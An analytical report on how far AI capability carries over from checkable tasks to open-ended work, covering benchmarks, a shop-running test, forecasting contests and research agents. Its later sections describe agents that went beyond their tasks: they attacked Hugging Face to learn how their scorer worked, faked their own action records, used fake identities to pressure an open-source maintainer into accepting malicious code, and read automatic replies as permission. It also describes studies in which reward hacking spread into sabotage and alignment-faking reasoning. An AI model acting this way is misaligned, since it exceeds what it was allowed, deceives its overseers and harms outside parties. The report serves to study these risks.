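Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, tried six models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's index of general capability, which combines benchmark scores, so ranking high on it was not enough to meet that standard. These results come from a single employer, and a model could fall short of the standard and still be very useful.

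The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 paid projects that freelancers had already completed in fields such as design, architecture and video. The projects took a median of about 11 hours of human work. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version, and the best of the first agents tested met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. Those agents are now more than a year old, so the result may not hold for current ones. It also doesn't isolate planning, because much of the work involved images, sound or three-dimensional models.

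### Long jobs on a computer

Tasks in OSWorld, the computer-use test that Amodei cited, usually took an agent fewer than 30 steps. The successor described in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 tasks, which take more than 250 steps on average. Most of them require carrying information from one program or service to another, and a person needs a median of about 1.6 hours per task.

The benchmark has two scores, which can differ widely. The full-completion score counts a task only if the agent meets every requirement, while the partial score averages how much of each task the agent got right. If every task had ten equal requirements and an agent had a 90 percent chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, its partial score would be about 90 percent and its full-completion score about 35 percent. An employer who needs expenses filed correctly cares about the full-completion score.

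*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) summarizes the failures that the benchmark's developers studied. These include losing track of constraints, mishandling information picked up along the way, overlooking parts of the computer's state that aren't on the screen, and not checking the result. Optimists had hoped that training on mathematics and code would teach the habits that prevent these failures.

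Comparisons between agents can also mislead. In *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), the agent could send commands directly to the computer as well as use the mouse and keyboard, which most of the official baselines could not. The same language model served as the agent, the simulated user who answered its questions, and the evaluator wherever a model had to judge, although model judgment accounts for only about 12 percent of the OSWorld 2.0 score. Programs determine the rest, and the websites are imitations that a researcher can restart, so a developer could train on something very like OSWorld 2.0 even though it is long and realistic.

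### A month of running a shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, with no way to restart. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Anthropic ran the test with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems. The model was told to make a profit by stocking popular products bought from wholesalers, and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Willison's *Project Vend* lists its tools, which included web search, a place to keep notes, a channel for talking to customers and control over prices.

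The model did well at first. When employees asked for unusual goods, such as a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found suppliers. It also noticed when stock was running low and reordered. In each of these tasks, the next step was clear and the model soon learned whether that step had worked.

The model did worse at deciding what was worth selling. One customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost about $15 online. The model replied that it would keep the request in mind, passing up a profit of roughly $85. When employees started asking for cubes of tungsten, a dense metal, it quoted prices before finding out what the cubes would cost, then sold them at a loss.

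Employees persuaded the model to give out discount codes and sometimes free goods. One of them pointed out that a discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when nearly all the customers worked at Anthropic. The model agreed and said it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days. It was also confused about its own identity for a time. The shop had lost money by the end.

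None of the failed decisions needed difficult reasoning. A model that can solve competition problems can subtract $15 from $100, but this one didn't do so when it mattered, and it didn't keep to a conclusion it had already reached. Its training as a helpful assistant probably made this worse, since it tried to please customers when the plan called for bargaining with them. If so, a habit from training carried over into a setting where it did harm.

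The second phase went better. The model was first Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, the shop had software for keeping track of customers, and another AI served as its chief executive. Anthropic opened branches in New York and London while the business still could not reliably make a profit on its most popular items. The Decoder reported that weeks with a loss eventually became rare, but that legal mistakes and manipulation by customers remained a problem. The improvement may have come from the stronger models or from the extra software and supervision, since Anthropic changed both and kept adjusting the set-up.

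Andon Labs also runs a simulated version, which allows comparison between models. Epoch AI's page *Vending-Bench 2* describes a benchmark in which a model manages a vending machine for a simulated year, dealing with dishonest suppliers, negotiations and daily fees. The score is the average of five runs. In a later test, three models competed on one busy street and could write to each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it, while Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

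The competition includes rivals' responses to a price, which a judge could not assess by reading the bicycle company's market plan. But the rivals were other language models, which may be easier for a language model to predict than a Brazilian distributor is. The balance ranks three models only against each other, not against a human shopkeeper.

### Forecasting against people and markets

Forecasting contests allow models to be compared with people and checked against what actually happens. In ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, models and people forecast future events and are scored by the Brier score, where lower is better. The human standard is a group of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier tournaments.

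| Report | Models | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* | 0.101 (GPT-4.5) | 0.081 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* | 0.017 behind | First place |
| Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* | Several about level | About level |

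The last of these reports dates from July 2026, a few months ahead of the institute's projection. The comparison is seriously limited because the superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024 and have answered none of the same questions as the newest models. The institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty but acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

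Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that models which keep improving were being compared with an old, fixed human baseline. Earlier in the year, its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) argued that people were well ahead on questions taken from prediction markets, scoring about 0.039 against 0.059 for the best AI (lower is better). A forecaster who gave 80 percent to everything that happened would score 0.040, and one who gave 76 percent would score 0.058, so the gap is real but not huge. The company also noted that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary table in March, but only one still did in April. Its business depends on the answer, but its point about the old baseline is correct, and the institute makes it too.

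Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared forecasters with the market instead of with people. On market questions, ForecastBench tells each forecaster the current price, so anyone could match the market by copying it. By August the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters. Among those with enough settled questions, 442 had scored worse than they would have by copying the price, and none had clearly beaten it after Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Without that allowance, the usual 5 percent standard would flag about 26 of 527 forecasters by luck. One AI system and the superforecasters' median came closest to clearly beating the price.

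Claims based on past events are weaker still. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such claims, describes a system that scored 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111 on two rounds whose outcomes were already known. The system's developers found leaked information in 1.65 percent of search results. They also ran a live test, but its 64 questions were too few to distinguish the system's performance from the market's.

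Forecasting is the part of open-world planning where models have come closest to the best people, though forecasters don't influence the events they predict. Some of the leading entries in July also used models a company had trained specifically for forecasting, so their results provide little evidence about transfer from mathematics.

### Research without an answer key

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an AI agent on research questions whose answers weren't yet public. They took the questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, received each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credits for experiments and unrestricted web access. The researchers who wrote the papers, and who had worked on the same questions for months,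 then reviewed what the agent had written.

Both authors clearly rejected the agents' papers, giving one an overall score of 2 out of 6 and the other 1, and both were confident in their scores. The agents had done all the engineering without help, and the directions they first proposed were close to those the authors had taken. But the agents then tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented inconclusive results as substantive negative findings.

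They had time and money to do better, since both stopped with more than half of the model budget unspent. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They revised details but never the overall approach, so the backtracking that reasoning models show in mathematics did not extend to abandoning a weak research design.

Repeated feedback from AI reviewers didn't make the agents' papers good enough either. The reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats. This matters for the hope that an AI critic can stand in for a verifier, because the reviewers could recognize a bad paper and the agents still could not produce a good one. A failed software test usually points to something that can be fixed, while a reviewer's complaint that the data don't support the conclusion may require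 a different experiment.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Two papers are still a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan, who also took part, had previously argued that AI would struggle with such tasks. Blind review would remove some of this bias but is unreliable in other ways. When NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the one that gets in.

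Coming up with good ideas is still hard when a verifier can check them. In a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, training time shows whether an idea works. METR let six models start from a record that people had already improved dozens of times. With up to $10,000 per run, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1 and 1.5 percent faster, respectively, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR estimates that people spend about $2,500 for each percent of improvement, or $10,000 for about 4 percent, though it calls the estimate very uncertain. The contest's maintainer thought most of the models' ideas were usable but many weren't very original.

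When attempts are scored by time, developers can make up for ordinary ideas by trying many of them. Kirgis and colleagues mention a larger automated search by the company Prime Intellect that reportedly beat its human baseline on this kind of task. Nobody can run the same search for a paper's central argument, because an expert would have to read each candidate.

### Both sides' predictions

Optimists expected skill at short tasks to extend to long ones, and in software it has, contrary to the forecast in *A Bear Case*. Time horizons grew from about two hours for GPT-5 to about a week for GPT-6 Astra in little more than a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on computing power. METR's November results show no slowdown yet, with time horizons still doubling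 every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold each year.

The two sides also disagreed about whether open-ended work would follow checkable work after a delay or fall further behind. The answer depends on how reliable the work has to be. If we treat OpenAI's two groups of tasks as jobs of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours and fit METR's curve to the success rates on each, the 50 percent horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 15 minutes in October, doubling every five months. But the 80 percent horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes. Two points are very little to fit a curve to, and the 80 percent horizons are far shorter than the shortest tasks in the data.

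In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used more of OpenAI's data, adjusted for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and also got 16 minutes. He estimates about 9 minutes for Google's internal work. Extrapolating METR's benchmark to current models would give horizons 33 and 41 times as long. Naam concludes that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing every month.

Part of that gap comes from the human times used for comparison. METR's contractors start without any background, and Naam mentions an estimate that an expert in the relevant field could be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's figures refer to such experts, a 33-fold gap could shrink to about threefold. Even so, agents evidently became much better at occasionally finishing hard jobs while remaining unreliable at easy ones. This gives grounds for both optimism and scepticism, but reliability matters more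 than occasional success for a launch that happens only once.

The evidence from research and shopkeeping favours the sceptics on judgment, but it doesn't show a fixed limit. Anthropic's shop went from losing money to mostly making it, and METR's evaluation designs reached the required standard within a year. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained forecasters has held so far, though only by a small margin. A clear AI lead over superforecasters in the institute's new round, rather than parity, would contradict it.

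### Transfer or direct training

Laboratories rarely publish their training environments, so an improvement at any of these tasks may come from transfer or from practice on similar tasks. There is some reason to suspect direct practice in every case.

| Task | Reason to suspect direct practice |
|---|---|
| METR's software tasks | Developers train heavily on software, machine learning and cybersecurity |
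| Computer use | Developers build imitation websites and programs to train on |
| Running a shop | A simulated business can be restarted thousands of times |
| Forecasting | Some leading entries use models trained on forecasting questions |
| AI research | Laboratories want to automate it and employ experts who can grade attempts |

*How to game the METR plot* explains how this could affect the time horizon. METR's suite had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for leading models at the time, and most were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning problems. OpenAI had said publicly that it was targeting these skills in its coding models, and data companies sell similar tasks. Solving one or two more of the 14 tasks would noticeably raise a model's time horizon, so a developer could do this unintentionally by training on what its customers want.

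To predict how a model will do on other tasks, we need to know how it was trained as well as its scores. Suppose two models both improve from 10 to 30 percent at designing evaluations, one after practising on 500 evaluation designs that experts had graded, and the other after training only on mathematics and code. The second model's gain suggests that it has also improved at other unfamiliar work, perhaps including writing a market plan, while the first may have learned only to design evaluations.

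Failures are easier to interpret than successes. If a model does badly at research after its developer has trained it on mathematics, code and possibly research itself, then neither transfer nor direct practice has been enough so far. The rejected papers and useless evaluation designs are therefore informative even though outsiders don't know the training data. But these failures come from particular models using particular tools, and better software around the model can prevent some of them, as it may have done in Anthropic's shop.

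Kirgis and colleagues used unpublished papers, so their agents could not have seen the answers, but a laboratory could still have trained a model on hundreds of similar research projects. Ruling that out would require a list of the training environments, or two models that differ only in whether they were trained on such projects.

Outside investigators with privileged access can't always settle such questions in public either. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR examine internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted most of what METR had found most informative, because the details could help other developers. A list of training environments would be commercially sensitive for the same reason. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations,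 so publishing it might not have settled the question.

In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review based on early users' reports, Zvi Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted. He also finds it very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. Long training against verifiers and judges might produce this pattern, but OpenAI hasn't published which tasks it trained the model on, and a reviewer's impression can't establish what they were.

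## Behaviour outside the assigned task

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents attacked another company's servers to find out how their task was marked, instead of putting their effort into the task itself. The need for a verifier did not confine these agents to the task that the verifier marked.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden piece of text as proof. By one estimate, 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness, so many agents had an impossible task. The test's developers hadn't intended this.

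OpenAI later let three outside investigators work at its offices for six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reconstructs the events from about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but some found a way to leave messages for others. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

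Within hours of making contact, the agents had a shortcut to the right answer for any of their tasks. They didn't use it because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a second check, in which another model would read the record of each run and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified weakness. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the shortcut would have earned full marks. The agents spent the following days looking for a way to make a cheat look legitimate. They turned to Hugging Face, hoping to find records of other ExploitGym runs that would reveal how the scorer worked.

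Wijk and colleagues therefore conclude that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. In July, Fortune (2026) had described the agents as looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. The later account fits the facts better, because the agents could already produce the answers and many were confident their task had no legitimate solution to steal.

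The agents organized themselves, and one with a large budget took over as coordinator. It sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and in a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to it. Some agents risked ruining their own tasks to run experiments that would inform the others. Others worked on falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the records contain small, successful tests of this. In the reasoning that the investigators read, the purpose was always to deceive the scorer, never people.

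Most of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. By then, no agent had found a general way to fool the scorer.

The records were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, do most of the reading. It made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. The investigators warn that it may have made the agents look better coordinated than they were.

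### Aiming at the score or using a trained skill

One reading of the incident is that training against verifiers produced planners that pursue a high score and will act in the real world to get it. An agent trying only to solve its task would have reported that the task was impossible, but these agents kept going, some for days. About 95 percent of those involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI calls "highly-persistent". OpenAI also says that agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May, so this kind of behaviour began before the test.

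The other reading is that the agents used a skill OpenAI had trained and could check, but on the wrong target. The skill was breaking into software, which OpenAI had asked them to do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks and notes that the models had reduced safeguards. On this reading, the need for a verifier still limits which skills a model acquires, but not where the model applies them.

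The two readings are compatible, because the first is mostly about the agents' goals and the second about their abilities.

The evidence on aims favours the first reading, though the agents wanted more than a high score. They recognized that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". An agent that cared only about its own score would not have risked its task for the others. In many cases the risk was small, because the recruiting agents looked for volunteers with little budget left or no chance of passing. One researcher told the investigators that these agents had been trained to collaborate in certain situations.

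The evidence on ability mostly favours the second reading. A computer responds to an attempted break-in within seconds, so the agents could tell at nearly every step whether they were making progress. Dividing the work among hundreds of agents came closer to open-world planning, because nobody had specified the setting for them, they couldn't restart Hugging Face, and its staff eventually acted against them.

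The planning was uneven, though. The whole effort was meant to get around a check that didn't exist. The coordinator also sent agents to look at Hugging Face's servers on the chance that they were connected to the programs in the test, but the agents found no sign of this. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had also stuck with weak plans.

The training records might show how much each reading explains. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of such incidents to check whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misconduct. The August investigation did not cover this. Observing agents on work unrelated to hacking could also help distinguish the readings. For example, a score-seeking agent at the bicycle company might investigate how the owners compile the monthly sales report.

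### Attacks on real and simulated projects

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident two weeks later. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, agents also took a total of 19 actions against real people or organizations on the internet.

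| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained effort to get malicious code into a public open-source project, so they are not 19 independent pieces of evidence. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but wrote that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

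AISI had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous requests and actions. OpenAI adds that the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that the challenge had no legitimate solution. Those runs resembled ExploitGym, but the faulty prompt can't fully explain the misbehaviour, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI is unsure to what extent the agents mistook the real world for part of the exercise.

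The agent's attempt to win over a maintainer is more relevant to transfer than its hacking, because gaining a stranger's trust, unlike breaking into a network, is not easy to verify or rehearse. The agent evidently had some idea of how to gain the maintainer's trust, perhaps from accounts of real attacks in its pretraining text, but it failed.

In September, AISI reported on a test that recreated this kind of attack in a simulation. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent and the older GPT-5.5 in none. The cyber classifiers were again off. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed parts of the local environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It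 often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

Some of the difference between the models may come from ability. Suppose Astra and Sol each attempted an attack in half of their runs. Astra would reach 29.2 percent if 58 percent of its attempts succeeded, and Sol would reach 6.3 percent if 13 percent succeeded. The two would then be equally likely to leave the task, but Astra would be better at completing attacks. However, AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned activity more often overall, including creating fake identities and posting comments against accurate security reviews, so the gap probably isn't due to skill alone.

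By contrast, OpenAI's safety documentation for Astra reports that the model stayed within its authorized scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's tests. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI as finding that Sol went beyond the authorized target 48 percent of the time and Astra 0 percent.

Both sets of results could be correct if the tests put the models in different situations. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that AISI gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts, so the permitted methods already seemed not to work. A model could respect its limits in nearly all of its work and still break them in that situation. Suppose the situation arises once in every 1,000 tasks, and the model then completes an attack 29.2 percent of the time. A developer who tested the model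 on 1,000 randomly chosen tasks would have about a 75 percent chance of seeing no attack.

AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of the September results, because the model may behave differently if it detects signs of a simulation. It might attack more freely because it infers that there is no real victim, or hold back because it infers that it is being tested.

### When cheating spreads

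The July incidents show agents pursuing a score outside their task, but they can't show that training caused it. Anthropic researchers MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues had tested that link the year before in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on some of Anthropic's real programming environments, choosing ones they knew were vulnerable to those cheats.

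The model learned to cheat, as the researchers had expected. At the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in ways that no verifier had rewarded. When the researchers asked about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about how to appear well behaved while hiding other aims. When they had it work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time. Standard safety training with chat-style prompts made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

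In a further experiment, the researchers changed a line of the training instructions to say that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated almost all the time, but its other misconduct fell by 75 to 90 percent.

This result challenges the claim that training selects only for differences its signal can detect. The verifier rewarded the same cheats with and without the extra line, yet the two models behaved very differently elsewhere. The wording seems to have changed what the models learned from the reward, so that one learned to break rules and get away with it, while the other learned to do what its instructions allowed.

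The experiment also complicates the debate between Ngo and Christiano over whether a model would remain obedient or keep seeking high scores after training. Sabotaging a safety project earns no points, so the aim of scoring well can't have carried over unchanged. The model had apparently become more willing to break rules in general.

MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model how to cheat and picked environments where cheating would work, so they showed that the spread can occur, but not how often it occurs in ordinary training. A developer that finds and closes most of the loopholes in its environments gives the model far less cheating to learn from. Preventing the cheating also worked as a remedy in the study, as did more varied safety training.

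Good conduct can spread as well. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that training on good traits improved results on 44 of 53 evaluations. If the training had no effect and each evaluation were a coin toss, 44 or more would improve less than once in a million tries. The real odds are less extreme because evaluations that measure similar things tend to improve together, and the count doesn't show how large the improvements were. Still, the result offers some support for Ngo's hope that good habits could carry over to new tasks.

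Together, the two findings suggest that conduct transfers more readily than one would expect from the sceptics' account of skill. A model that has read about both keeping and breaking rules may need only a small change to become slightly more or less willing to break one, but learning how a Brazilian distributor thinks requires information the model may never have seen.

### Persuasion that can be counted

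Hacking is the easiest harmful skill to check, but some kinds of persuasion are almost as easy. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint from researchers at AISI and the University of Oxford, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money.

A program can count donations immediately, and a fundraiser can approach thousands of strangers at once. Randomly assigning people to different ways of asking makes the groups comparable, so there is no need to ask the same person twice from the same starting point. Suppose one way of asking gets donations from 10 percent of people and another from 12 percent. By the same standard calculation that gave 1,600 trials for the lawyer's surprise witness, about 3,900 people in each group would give a good chance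 of detecting the difference. A large website could reach that many in a day.

In an earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Training directly for persuasiveness increased the effect on people's opinions by up to 51 percent, and changing the prompt increased it by up to 27 percent. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues saw a similar loss of accuracy in the models they trained on medical rubrics.

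The donation result is the closest test so far of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion, and it is evidence against the general idea behind it. It doesn't settle the question, because their prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interests. Many people are glad to have given to charity, and losing an argument to a debater does people no harm. Persuading a company's finance director to approve a ruinous contract would be a different achievement, and much harder to train for, because the director can be asked only a few times and will consult other people.

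The result does not show where the ability came from. A model may be good at persuasion because people rated persuasive answers highly during RLHF, because its pretraining text is full of arguments, or because reasoning practice helped it find the relevant facts. In any of these cases, a developer who wanted a more persuasive model would not need to rely on transfer.

### Which parts of the limiting argument survive

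The people who ran the July tests had switched off safeguards, which matters a great deal for judging the danger to the public. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the guardrails on its released products would have detected the incident as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues did not assess this, but think the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. The lack of safeguards matters less for judging what training had produced, because a classifier is a separate filter around the model, and removing it shows what the model tries to do when it isn't blocked. The investigators understood that OpenAI had not built the internal research model to comply with every request, and GPT-5.6 Sol was already publicly available.

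Simulated targets are a weakness of the September results only. Hugging Face and the open-source maintainer were real.

The incidents are hard to interpret mainly because they all began with hacking tasks. Developers can train that skill directly, so the agents' success at it is little evidence of transfer. There is also a selection effect, because cybersecurity tests are where developers give a model difficult targets, large budgets and few restrictions. Agents doing office work might behave the same way if their tasks were impossible and they had days to work on them, but these incidents provide no evidence either way.

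A December result shows how far the trained skill had come when the agents stayed within their task. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network that AISI built without a planned route in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The newer Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168. AISI gave the models only an objective, and they formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools. However, neither people nor an AI responded to the intrusion, and an error in the network's set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

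The limiting argument is weakest where it assumes that an AI system must be good at steering long, contested, one-off events to be dangerous. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed a checkable skill, persistence and a reason to use that skill on someone else's computers. Most of their steps brought quick feedback, and the damage didn't depend on a sound long-term plan. An AI system that succeeded at persuading strangers would also weaken this assumption if someone used it for fraud.

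The claim that training selects only for what its signal detects still holds for the ideal formula, but Anthropic's experiment shows that it can fail for a real model. AISI's network is another counterexample to the claim that practical signals exist only for short tasks. After 15 hours of work, a developer can check the result instantly, then reset the network and start again.

The incidents are much weaker evidence against the claim that skill stays close to the tasks that training selected for. Agents planned for days in the real world, but nearly everything they did well was hacking or something their developers may have trained them to do, such as working in groups. The clearest exception is the attempt to deceive the open-source maintainer, which required the agent to anticipate the maintainer's suspicions and plan how to overcome them. When the maintainer challenged the code in public,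 the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name.
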